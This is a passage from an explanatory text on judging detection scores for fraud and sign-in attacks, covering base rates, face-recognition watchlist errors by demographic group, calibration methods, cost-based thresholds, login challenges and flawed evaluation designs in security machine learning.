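Even at the setting that caught the most fraud, the tools missed at least 70% of it. At least 85% of the payments they flagged were legitimate, even though the false-positive rate was only about 0.06%. These results are about what Bayes' rule predicts when fraud is rare, and they don't show that the tools were bad. Stripe offered the figures as rough guidance and told customers to test the score on their own past payments.

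The page also reported that the card networks' own tools had 2% precision and a 2% detection rate, and affected 0.10% of volume. Multiplying precision by the share of volume affected and dividing by the detection rate gives the base rate of fraud, which is 2 or 3 in 10,000 for each of Stripe's settings but 10 in 10,000 for the networks' tools. The two sets of figures probably describe different payments or different ways of counting, which weakens the comparison.

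From February to September 2024, the New Zealand supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tried a face-recognition system in 25 stores. The system, which affected who could stay in a shop, compared every visitor's face with a watchlist of people who had caused serious harm there. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), it scanned 225,972,004 faces, many of them more than once, and raised 1,742 alerts. Of these, 1,208 were confirmed matches, a precision of 69%.

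Precision was this high because the system raised an unconfirmed alert only once in about 420,000 scans. But the counts omit people on the watchlist who walked in without triggering an alert, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

Two trained employees had to check each alert before anyone acted on it. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff still approached nine misidentified people and asked two of them to leave. Those nine errors are 0.5% of the 1,742 alerts. But Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports that around half of alerts led to an approach, so about 1% of the people approached were misidentified. In *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*, Consumer NZ also objected to the denominator used in earlier figures, because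 nobody knows how many of the other matches were wrong.

The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error, which is only part of the explanation. Consumer NZ describes several of the cases it examined as starting with an incorrect match by the software. The check stopped many bad alerts, but it was not an independent safeguard if employees tended to believe the system.

The true number of errors may also be higher. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, by Sagen, cites the full inquiry report's estimate of up to 13 failed checks and a further 104 cases with unclear or incomplete records. Sagen treats all 117 as potential failures, which would be 6.7% of alerts. This is best read as an upper limit, since a missing note doesn't mean staff approached the wrong person. With records this poor, the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6.7% of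 alerts.

Foodstuffs North Island raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. The company's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the current setting as 93% and states that two people still check alerts. These percentages are thresholds on the software's matching score, so a setting of 93% doesn't mean that 93% of alerts are correct.

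A newer trial had better results. Foodstuffs South Island reports 531 confirmed matches in three Christchurch stores between October 2025 and January 2026, with no recorded misidentifications. However, a system that got 1 match in 180 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 531 matches. The company's announcement also omits the total number of alerts, so readers cannot work out how many of them staff rejected.

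### Errors by group

An average error rate can be low while one group of people suffers most of the errors. Face recognition has the best evidence on this, because NIST tests algorithms from many companies on the same photographs. NIST calls any wrong match between two people a "false positive", but the consequences depend on the use. If a banking app wrongly matches a thief's face to the account owner's, the thief gets in, which is a false negative in the sense used so far. A shop that wrongly matches a visitor to its watchlist puts an innocent person under suspicion, which is a false positive in both senses.

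For the tests that NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes, NIST sets one threshold per algorithm, at which 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a wrong match overall. It then measures the rate for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST researcher, gives results for one algorithm from 2023:

| Group | Wrong matches |
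|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The rate for the older Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the young Polish men. If a thief tries to pass as someone of the same sex, age and origin, the Nigerian women have far weaker protection. All three rates are higher than the overall 3 in 100,000, probably because the overall figure includes pairs of people who look nothing alike.

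Wrong matches between different people occur even with excellent photographs. NIST explains that an algorithm may give one group generally higher similarity scores, for example because its training data included too few people from that group. Failures to recognise the same person depend more on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height may catch very tall or short people at a bad angle. A better camera may therefore stop an app from rejecting its owner, but it won't do much about an algorithm that confuses two older women.

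Searching a watchlist produces more false alerts because the system compares each visitor with everyone on the list. In one of Grother's examples, a casino has 500 known cheats on its list and uses an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in a million. About 1 visitor in 2,000 triggers a false alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five. In another example from Grother, the system searches for 1,000 people from each of two groups, whose rates of wrong matches differ by a factor of 100. One group gets 200 false alerts (20%) and the other gets 8 (0.8%), so the average of about 10% is far from the rate in either group. At the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, a watchlist system produced thousands of false matches.

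Grother advises organisations to collect their own error rates, watch for differences between groups, and avoid algorithms where those differences are large. Raising the threshold also reduces wrong matches, but the system then fails to recognise more of the people it should. Some of the differences between groups may be shrinking. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between groups are falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms, which perform a related task.

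An organisation can only find differences in error rates between groups if it records errors by group. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner could not be fully confident that the supermarket system was fair to Māori and Pacific people, because its developers had trained it overseas. The trial could have provided evidence, but according to Sagen the stores kept no adequate record of misidentifications by ethnicity or gender. Even with such a record, the nine known errors would be too few to compare several groups. Published rates should therefore include the number of cases behind them, so that readers can tell whether there is no difference between groups or too little data to detect one.

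### Errors by kind of attack

Detection rates need the same breakdown. Suppose 90 of the example service's 100 daily attacks come from programs on rented servers that try leaked passwords, and 10 come from people who know the victim, such as a former partner on the same home network. A model that catches all of the first kind and none of the second has an overall detection rate of 90%, but a rate of 0% for someone hiding from a former partner.

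Breaking down the detection rate by type of attack also helps a service anticipate changes. If attacks by people who know the victim rise from 10 a day to 50 and nothing else changes, the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 64%, even though the model detects each type of attack as well as before. With separate rates, the service could predict this fall instead of just seeing it happen without knowing the cause, and could require a security key for the accounts most exposed to these attacks.

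## When a score can be read as a probability

A receiver can read a score as a probability only if the score is calibrated. Nothing so far justifies reading the 0.87 that the security firm's model gave the claims handler's login as an 87% chance that somebody else was signing in. The isolation forest described earlier, for example, gives a typical event a score of 0.5, although hardly any events are attacks.

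A score is calibrated if, among all cases that receive the score p, a share p are attacks:

P(attack | score = p) = p, for every value p that the model gives.

If the scores are calibrated, about 200 of every 10,000 sign-ins scored 0.02 should be attacks. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so the fact that the claims handler's login was legitimate doesn't alone make its score of 0.87 wrong. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, about 13 of every 100 logins with that score would be legitimate.

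### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

One in 10,000 sign-ins on the example service is an attack. A model that gives every sign-in a score of 0.0001 is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for access decisions because it gives attackers and employees the same score.

A model that gives every attack a score of 0.6 and every legitimate sign-in a score of 0.4 ranks them perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1. A threshold of 0.5 would catch every attack with no false alerts. But both scores are badly wrong as probabilities, because all of the sign-ins scored 0.6 are attacks and none of those scored 0.4 are.

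Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 repairs the model with the perfect ranking. No such replacement can help the constant score, because it contains no information about individual cases. Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021) prove in *Classifier Calibration* that any conversion that keeps all scores in the same strict order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. So even a very good ROC curve is no evidence that a vendor's scores are probabilities.

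### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the usual way to check whether a score can be read as a probability. An analyst sorts past cases into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots each bin's average score against the share of its cases that were attacks. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, the analyst takes the gap between the average score and the share of attacks, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

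ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of attacks in bin − average score in bin|.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the width of the bins. Suppose half of all cases score 0.02 and half score 0.08, but 8% of the first half and 2% of the second half are attacks, the reverse of what the scores predict. With bins of width 0.1, all cases fall into one bin, where the average score and the share of attacks are both 5%, so the ECE is 0. With bins of width 0.05, it is 0.06. Liu (2026) also notes in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that equal-width bins give biased results on small samples, and therefore reports a second measure.

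The Brier score doesn't require sorting predictions into bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a legitimate case. Better ranking and better calibration both lower it, so a change in the score doesn't show which one changed.

Both measures can look excellent while the scores that trigger action are badly wrong. Suppose the example service's model produces only two scores:

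| Score | Sign-ins a day | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 999,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

The high score overstates the risk tenfold, but it applies to only one sign-in in 1,000, so the ECE is 0.001 × 0.81, or about 0.0008. The Brier score is also small, at about 0.00075, but giving every sign-in a constant score of 0.0001 would get 0.0001, which is more than seven times better. A buyer should therefore compare any Brier score with that of a constant, and ask for the reliability of the highest scores to be reported separately.

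High scores are hard to check because they are rare. If 18 of 20 cases scored around 0.9 are attacks, the true share of attacks at that score could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A team can often repair a badly calibrated model without retraining it. To do this, the team needs past cases with known ground truth. These should be separate from the training data, because models tend to be overconfident about cases they were trained on.

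Platt scaling assumes that an S-shaped curve connects score and probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)), where s is the model's score.

1. The team scores the held-out cases and marks each as 1 (attack) or 0 (legitimate).
2. A program finds the values of a and b that make these outcomes most probable.
3. The service passes each new score through the finished curve.

If the program finds a = 12 and b = −13, a score of 0.87 becomes a probability of about 7%, and 0.5 becomes about 0.09%. Temperature scaling, a related method for neural networks, adjusts a single number to make all probabilities more or less extreme.

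Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The seven sign-ins used earlier to explain the ROC curve have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The method uses these outcomes as its first estimates and averages adjacent estimates wherever they fall. The estimate falls from 1 at score 0.7 to 0 at 0.8, so both become 0.5. The estimate of 1 at score 0.4 is now higher than the 0.5 that follows, so the method averages all three cases, and each becomes two thirds. With no drops left, a score up to 0.3 means a probability of 0%, a score from 0.4 to 0.8 means 67%, and 0.9 means 100%.

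That 100% is based on a single attack, which is a good reason not to use isotonic regression on very small samples. Yousef and colleagues compared calibration methods in about 24,000 simulated set-ups and on several security datasets. No method was best overall, but they recommend Platt's method as the default because it performed acceptably almost everywhere. With plenty of data, the methods gave nearly the same results.

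They also tested a way to combine scores from several detectors by fitting one curve to all the scores together, which is relevant to an insurer that buys ratings from two firms. The combination had a better square root of the Brier score than each detector alone in at least 80% of the simulated set-ups, and in nearly all of them once there were more than 40 labelled cases of each kind. The combined probabilities were closer to their true values in fewer than a tenth of the set-ups, so the benefit probably came from more information about each case rather than better calibration.

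Calibration can also reveal that a score is worthless. In 39,427 records from a security operations centre, an alert system rated severity from 0 to 5. About 6% of the records with the top severity were intrusions, almost exactly the share among all records. In another dataset, the rule-based detector Suricata gave attack traffic and harmless traffic nearly identical scores. A packet scored 0 out of 5 had a roughly even chance of being malicious, although an analyst would naturally have read that score as safe.

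### Correcting for a different base rate

Attacks are so rare that developers often train a model on an artificial mixture, such as half attacks and half legitimate sign-ins. The model's probabilities are then correct, at best, only when half of all sign-ins are attacks.

The correction is easiest to derive with odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. Let b be the base rate in the training data and L the number of times more common a given score is among attacks than among legitimate cases. Bayes' rule then takes the form

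p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b).

If the base rate in real use is b′ and L stays the same, the correct probability p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = L × b′ / (1 − b′).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose a model trained on data that is half attacks gives a sign-in a score of 0.9. The odds for that score are 9, and the training odds b / (1 − b) are 1. On the example service, b′ / (1 − b′) is 1/9,999, so the corrected odds are 9/9,999 and the probability of an attack is about 0.09%. This is nine times the base rate, so the score is informative, but the probability is only a thousandth of the 0.9 that the model gave. The model would have to output 0.9999 for the corrected probability to be 50%.

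Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stated that it holds only if nothing but the base rate has changed. Both attacks and legitimate cases must look the same as they did in training. If the firm trained its model on programs that try leaked passwords, but the insurer's thieves are mostly former partners of its employees, L is different and the formula gives a precise but wrong answer.

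Some ways of rebalancing data break this condition by themselves. SMOTE, a popular method, creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, which changes what a typical rare case looks like. Liu tested it on five public datasets, none of them about sign-ins, and found that the base-rate formula did not repair the resulting probabilities. However, ECE rose only slightly on average, from 0.052 to 0.061, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.021.

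Discarding common cases until the classes were equal did far more harm. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. But discarding them left only about 50 training cases, and a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly, so Liu attributes most of the increase to the tiny training set.

Developers may not notice such damage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) searched 76 papers on rebalancing methods and found none that used a calibration measure to evaluate a method. It also casts more doubt on repair than Liu does, citing simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not always work. Developers can avoid the problem by following Elkan's advice to train on the data as they are and account for the costs of errors when making the decision.

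### The cost threshold

With a calibrated probability, an organisation can calculate its threshold from the costs of its errors. Let c_FA be the cost of a false accept, which lets an attacker in, and c_FR the cost of a false reject, which turns away a legitimate user. If the probability of an attack is p, accepting costs p × c_FA on average and rejecting costs (1 − p) × c_FR. Rejecting is cheaper when

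p × c_FA > (1 − p) × c_FR, or p > c_FR / (c_FA + c_FR).

If a false accept costs $500 and a false reject $5, the threshold for rejection is 5/505, or about 0.0099, so the service should turn away someone with a 1% chance of being an attacker, even though 99 of every 100 such people are legitimate. A threshold of 0.5, the default in much software, would be right only if both errors cost the same.

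The threshold also depends on what is at stake in each case. If the user is about to transfer $50,000, a false accept would cost that much, and the threshold falls to 0.0001. That is the example service's base rate, so even an average sign-in would be too risky to accept without further proof.

Poor calibration costs money when it changes the service's decision. Suppose a sign-in has a true attack probability of 0.005, but the model reports 0.02. The service rejects it, at an average cost of 0.995 × $5 = $4.98, when accepting it would have cost 0.005 × $500 = $2.50. The error wastes about $2.48 per sign-in, or nearly $25,000 a day if it affects 10,000 sign-ins daily. Reporting a true probability of 0.3 as 0.9 costs nothing here, because the service rejects the sign-in either way. Calibration therefore needs to be best near the threshold, but few published figures measure it there.

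A receiver must also put the score and the threshold on the same scale before comparing them. For a model trained on data that is half attacks, the threshold of 0.0099 corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.99. An engineer who applied 0.0099 to the raw scores would turn away people whose actual chance of being attackers was as low as about one in a million.

### The challenge option

Most services have a third option, the step-up. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* extends the calculation to include it. If a challenge costs c_CH in friction and succeeds with probability ρ, its expected cost is

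c_CH + p × (1 − ρ) × c_FA + (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) × c_FR.

The service calculates the cost of accepting, challenging and rejecting a sign-in, then chooses the option with the lowest cost. The probability ρ that a challenge succeeds can vary with the circumstances of the sign-in, but for any one sign-in the formula uses the same ρ for impostors and legitimate users. Success has to mean that an impostor is stopped or that a legitimate user passes, and there is no reason for these two probabilities to be equal.

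*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured both at Google, using more than 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million challenges to users. The ranges in the last column cover familiar and unfamiliar devices or networks.

| Challenge | Phishing attacks stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Challenges users passed |
|---|---|---|---|
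| Tap a prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% | 35–38% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 96% | 76% | 45–62% |
| Name the registered phone number | 26% | 50% | 64–65% |

The challenges that stopped the most attackers were also the ones that users passed least often. Using the same ρ for attackers and legitimate users can therefore lead to the wrong action. For the sign-in with p = 0.005, if the friction of a challenge costs $0.10 and ρ = 0.9 for both groups, a challenge costs about $0.85 on average, compared with $2.50 for accepting. If the challenge stops 90% of attackers but only 38% of legitimate users pass, it costs about $3.43, and accepting becomes the cheapest option.

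However, a user who fails one challenge can still get in. Many users in the study abandoned the prompt or chose another method, and those on familiar devices could skip it after five seconds. Over 97% got into their accounts within a short period. If 97% of users get in and 90% of impostors are blocked, the challenge costs only $0.50 and is again the best choice. Attackers can also retry, so the 90% figure for a single challenge may overstate the protection. These figures date from 2017 and 2018, and an organisation would need its own, but the formula requires two probabilities.

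With these values, the single threshold becomes two. The service should accept a sign-in when the probability is below about 0.06%, challenge it between 0.06% and 8.7%, and reject it above 8.7%. The sign-in whose score of 0.9 became a probability of 0.09% would be challenged, whereas reading the 0.9 as a 90% probability would have led the service to reject it.

The model also has a formula for the total cost of a policy. It multiplies the false-accept, false-reject and challenge rates by their respective costs, adds the results, and then adds a penalty for exposing personal data. The formula works only if each rate is a share of all sign-ins. Biometrics specialists usually state the false-accept rate as a share of impostors, and using that rate for the example service would overstate the cost of fraud by a factor of 10,000.

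An average can obscure rare, catastrophic losses, so the model also penalizes the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The paper is theoretical. It assumes calibrated probabilities and known costs, acknowledges that both may be hard to estimate, and leaves tests on real financial systems to future work.

### What security studies find when they measure it

Recent studies of attack detectors report calibration ranging from nearly perfect to none. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) compared network intrusion detectors and found an ECE of about 0.02% for its own system and 7.67% for one neural network. *Meta-Quantum Ensemble Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also reports very small calibration errors on two datasets and recommends using such probabilities for automated responses.

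*VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) shows that scores that are well calibrated in testing can become unreliable when traffic changes. The study compared a small neural network that judges network connections with established methods on public traffic data. When the training and test data mixed traffic from the same days, every method was nearly perfect, with an ECE of at most 0.001. When the models had to judge a later day, which included a kind of attack absent from training, the ECE of all the trained classifiers rose to between 0.39 and 0.45, meaning their stated probabilities were off by about 40 percentage points on average. The new network still ranked attacks somewhat better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, so its ranking held up better than its calibration. The base-rate formula could not have corrected the probabilities, because more than the base rate had changed.

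The same study includes a real example similar to the constant score. After Platt scaling, the anomaly detector Kitsune had an ECE of only 0.037 on one dataset, but its area under the curve was 0.61, so a buyer who asked only about calibration would have missed how weakly it distinguished malicious from benign activity.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) therefore measures ranking and calibration separately, on files newer than the training data. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) demonstrates charts that raise an alarm when a model loses calibration during use, although its example is image classification.

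Whether scores are calibrated depends on the make-up of the test set. In *ObliVul*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested their detector of flaws in program code on 422 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. They report that the raw scores roughly matched the observed share of vulnerable functions and that temperature scaling made only small corrections. But the reported scores average 0.61 for vulnerable versions and 0.25 for repaired ones, or 0.43 overall. Because half the functions were vulnerable, calibrated scores would average 0.5. If these are averages of the same raw scores, the expected calibration error (ECE) must be at least 0.07.

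Half the functions in this test are vulnerable by design. If only 1 function in 100 were vulnerable in a real project, a score of 0.9 calibrated on the test would correspond to about an 8% chance that the function is vulnerable. Even this correction is doubtful, because the test's harmless functions were recently repaired and are not typical of harmless code.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a paper from the network company Cisco, ties each score to a false-positive rate instead of a probability. A score of 0.5 always means that 1 in 1,000 legitimate cases score at least as high, and 0.7 means 1 in 10,000. Engineers can set this scale using only legitimate cases, which are plentiful and change slowly, whereas attacks are few and change quickly. They reset the scale after each retraining so customers can keep their thresholds.

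Even so, checking the rarest scores takes a lot of data. By Berlin's rule of thumb, measuring a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 legitimate cases, and 1 in 10,000 takes 640,000. In a test on card payments, the scale was accurate at 1 in 1,000 (0.1005% instead of 0.1%). At 1 in 10,000, only 13 legitimate payments exceeded the threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%.

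A score on this scale still isn't a probability. At a score of 0.5, the detector caught 83% of fraud, and about 59% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. At the example service's lower base rate, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 8%. Berlin's method leaves the precision calculation to the receiver, who is usually the one who knows the base rate. A language model's statement that it is "90% confident" can't be read as a probability or a known error rate until someone has checked such statements against outcomes.

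### What a receiver can do with LOW or HIGH

Many receivers never see a number, because messages such as the CAEP event contain only a level. A higher level means a higher risk, at least when the levels come from the same detection and vendor. But HIGH could mean a 2% chance of an attack or a 90% chance, and a receiver needs the probability to choose between asking for a phone code and locking the user out.

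Vendors' documentation doesn't supply this missing information. *AZ 500* (2021), a Microsoft Q&A thread, quotes the company as saying that it gives no specific details of how it calculates risk. Microsoft describes sign-in risk as the probability that a request does not come from the account's owner, but describes the risk levels as its confidence that an unauthorised party knows the user's credentials. These are different events, because if a thief has the claims handler's password but she signs in herself, the sign-in is legitimate even though her credentials are compromised.

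Levels are hard to compare even within one product. Microsoft warns that its detection of anomalous sign-in tokens is more likely than normal to produce false positives at the low and medium levels. A MEDIUM from this detection is therefore weaker evidence than a MEDIUM from most others.

Vendors use different scales. Secureworks divides a score from 0 to 10 into five bands, with "high" running from 6.0 to 7.9 and "critical" above it. JumpCloud uses three levels (low, medium and critical) and compares each login with the user's own history (*Understand Access Risk Factors*). Treating 7 out of 10 as a 70% chance, or one vendor's "critical" as equivalent to another's, would be guesswork.

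A receiver can count confirmed attacks instead of guessing what a rating means. Suppose the insurance company investigates all 400 HIGH ratings it received in a year and confirms 12 attacks. At this company, a HIGH rating then means about a 3% chance of an attack, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 5.2%. With the costs used above, a challenge is the right response anywhere between 0.06% and 8.7%, so the whole range calls for a challenge rather than a lockout. This is the simplest form of calibration, with one bin for each level, and it uses the company's own base rate.

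Counting works only if the investigations establish whether an attack took place. A password reset that clears an alert, as in the Entra lockouts, doesn't count as a confirmed attack. Small samples also limit what the company can conclude. If it also received 60 MEDIUM ratings and found no attacks among them, the true share of attacks could still be as high as 5%, so the company couldn't yet conclude that MEDIUM is less serious than HIGH.

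The counts also become outdated when the vendor changes its rules. According to *Unified risk signals in Microsoft Entra ID Protection* (2026), an accumulation of weaker alerts could not previously raise a user's risk level by itself, but several medium or low signals together can now raise it to High. This change may well catch more attacks, but a customer who had worked out that High meant 3% would have to count again, because High now covers a different group of users.

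## Whether test results hold in use

Validation tests whether a signal performs well enough for one stated use. "Our model detects 95% of account takeovers" is too vague to validate. The insurance company could check a more specific claim, such as "For office staff in three countries, from January to June 2026, a threshold of 0.85 flagged 95% of takeovers with stolen passwords and 1% of legitimate sign-ins, and each flag led to a request for a phone code." If the company opens a night-time call centre, lowers the threshold or starts locking accounts instead of asking for codes, it is relying on a different claim, which the old test may not support.

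Some test results never held for real traffic because the test was easier than the actual task. Others held at first but later went out of date.

### Tests that are easier than the job

A developer usually divides past cases into a part for training the model and a part for testing it. The simplest way is to divide them at random, but for sign-ins this is a mistake because the model can then train on sign-ins that happened after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. Suppose the claims handler uses her new laptop every day after she buys it. A random split puts many of those later sign-ins into the training data, so her first sign-in from the laptop looks familiar in testing. Attacks raise the same problem, because a random split puts sign-ins from one criminal campaign in both parts. With a time-ordered split, the developer avoids this by training the model on everything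 before a certain date and testing it on everything after.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference for two published detectors of malicious Android apps, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. It used the F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate D as 2PD / (P + D). A perfect score is 1.

| Test design | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
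| Random split, 10% malicious apps | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malicious | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random split, 90% malicious apps | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 90% malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When a realistic 10% of apps were malicious, the time-ordered test cut the second detector's score by more than half. When 90% were malicious, the drop almost disappeared, but only because the score is useless at that proportion, where a program that flagged every app would get 0.95. The second detector's original paper reported scores of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious.

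These results are old and concern apps, so the drop may be a different size for sign-ins, but there is probably still a drop. Santillana's network detectors, described earlier, also went from nearly perfect to poor when they were tested on data from a later day.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten kinds of error. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of them, the data misrepresented the real problem at least partly. In 73%, the model was trained using information that would be unavailable in practice, for example because the researchers had tuned it on the test cases. Laboratory-only testing, unsuitable performance measures and unrealistic assumptions about attackers each affected more than half of the papers. The papers discussed only 22% of their errors.

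Such counts depend on judgement, and a paper can contain an error that doesn't change its conclusion. In a survey, 49 of the papers' authors agreed with 63% of the findings on average. Arp and colleagues therefore ran experiments to measure how much the errors affect results.

In one experiment, researchers took harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. A well-known detector caught 96% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught only 85%, although its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the features it relied on most to recognise harmless apps was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. A sign-in model could go wrong in the same way if the attacks in its training data came from one company's logs and the legitimate sign-ins from another's.

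Another experiment compared Kitsune, the anomaly detector that Santillana also tested, with a rule that only counted network packets in ten-second windows. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The recorded attack was so noisy that almost any method would have found it, but without the comparison Kitsune's result would have looked impressive.

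Problems persisted after that warning. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that use language models in security research or study the models' own security. It looked for nine kinds of error and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the errors found. It is hard to rule out that test data leaked into training, because companies often don't disclose what they trained a model on, and that may include published test cases. When the researchers deliberately let 20% of the test data leak into a model's final training, its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. The two reviews used different lists of errors, so comparing them can't show whether research practice improved in between.

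### Behavioural biometrics

Tests of behavioural biometrics, which recognises people by how they type, swipe or move, have a further weakness in how impostors are chosen. Researchers typically record a group of volunteers, train a model to distinguish one of them from the others, and then use those same others as the impostors in the test. The model has therefore been trained on every impostor's data, whereas in real use it will hardly ever have data on the person who steals the phone.

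*FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies of authentication by touchscreen gestures and found at least one of six design problems in each. Of the 25 studies where the choice of impostors was relevant and clear, 20 had trained the model on the impostors' data. The median study had about 40 users and two recording sessions, and two sessions are too few to show how people's behaviour changes over weeks.

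To measure the effects, Georgiev and colleagues recorded 515 people over 31 days. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects owners. Training on the impostors used in the test lowered this rate by 2.55 percentage points. Choosing training swipes at random from the whole period, including the future, lowered it by 3.8 points. Mixing phone models changed it by 3.2 to 5.8 points, because the software could partly recognise the phone instead of the person. In a common test set-up, the combined effect was 8.9 points, so a paper could report a rate of about 6% for a system whose true rate is 15%.

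The researchers also object to reporting results only for groups of swipes. Judging 20 swipes together is a legitimate design and more accurate than judging one, but it gives a thief 20 swipes of access before the system reacts. An error rate alone doesn't reflect that delay.

### A careful test with a poor result

Ghantasala and colleagues, whose sign-in detector did slightly worse than two simple methods, avoided several of these errors. Their protocol reserves the first 14 days of data for learning what is normal and tests only on later days. Anyone who writes rules for the system may see only data from the training period. Each method gets the same number of alerts per day. The protocol also requires comparison with simple methods, and tests that remove one part of the system or withhold one kind of attack from training.

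They applied a reduced form of it to 30 days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US research centre. The red team's own list of its attacks supplies the ground truth. The researchers scored each user's activity one day at a time. Of the 13,102 user-days in the 16-day test period, 60 contained red-team activity. If analysts had reviewed the ten highest-scoring user-days each day, 160 in total, they would have found:

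| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Real attacks among 160 alerts | Compromised users found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of newly visited computers | 0.76 | 3 | 3 |
| Isolation forest on simple counts | 0.76 | 11 | 5 |
| Full detector | 0.73 | 7 | 2 |

With only 60 positive cases, each area is uncertain by roughly 0.07 either way, so the gap of 0.03 may be chance and doesn't prove that the simple methods are better. Still, the added complexity brought no visible benefit on this data.

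The researchers also tried other settings, and a version that learned from seven days instead of 14 had an area of 0.775, slightly above both simple methods. They could have claimed success by reporting only the best version, but they had fixed their main configuration before seeing any results, so they reported that it had failed.

Even the precision of 4.4% (7 of 160) is too favourable, because the dataset included every account that the red team had used but only a tenth of the others. With all accounts included and the same threshold, false alerts could rise nearly tenfold and precision could fall to about 0.5%.

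Another part of the system sorts flagged activity into kinds of attack, such as repeated password guessing. The researchers tested this sorting model on artificial attacks added to real records, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.88. They warn that high scores were to be expected, since the same program generated the attacks and fixed the structure of the sorting rules. But when the model sorted the seven real red-team days that the detector had flagged, it labelled six of them "expected", the label for harmless activity.

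The system also performed poorly on most new kinds of attack. It is meant to send activity it can't classify to an expert. When the researchers removed one kind of attack from training and then tested on it, the system set aside 92.5% of attacks that scouted the network for targets, but only 3% to 30% of each of the other four kinds. It classified 83% of slow, quiet intrusions as expected activity.

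The test also differs from the intended use. The method is meant for company software in the cloud, where the system would know each employee's role, browser and application. The Los Alamos records, released in 2015, come from an internal network and contain none of that information. The full method might do better with it, but someone would have to test it in that setting.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

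A red team records which sign-ins were its attacks, but a service in real use has no such record. When it blocks a sign-in, it usually never finds out whether the user was legitimate. A legitimate user may call the help desk, but may also give up, as a thief does. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision to block or allow a sign-in determines which outcomes become known.

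Selective labels can make a new model look much better than it is. Suppose the example service blocks all 10,089 sign-ins that its model flags each day. The 90 attacks among them are never confirmed. The 10 attacks that the model misses go through, and victims later report them. The service then tests a second model on its confirmed attacks. If this model catches all 10 but none of the other 90, its measured detection rate is 100%, while its true rate is 10%. If the service switched to the second model, it would stop 10 attacks a day instead of 90.

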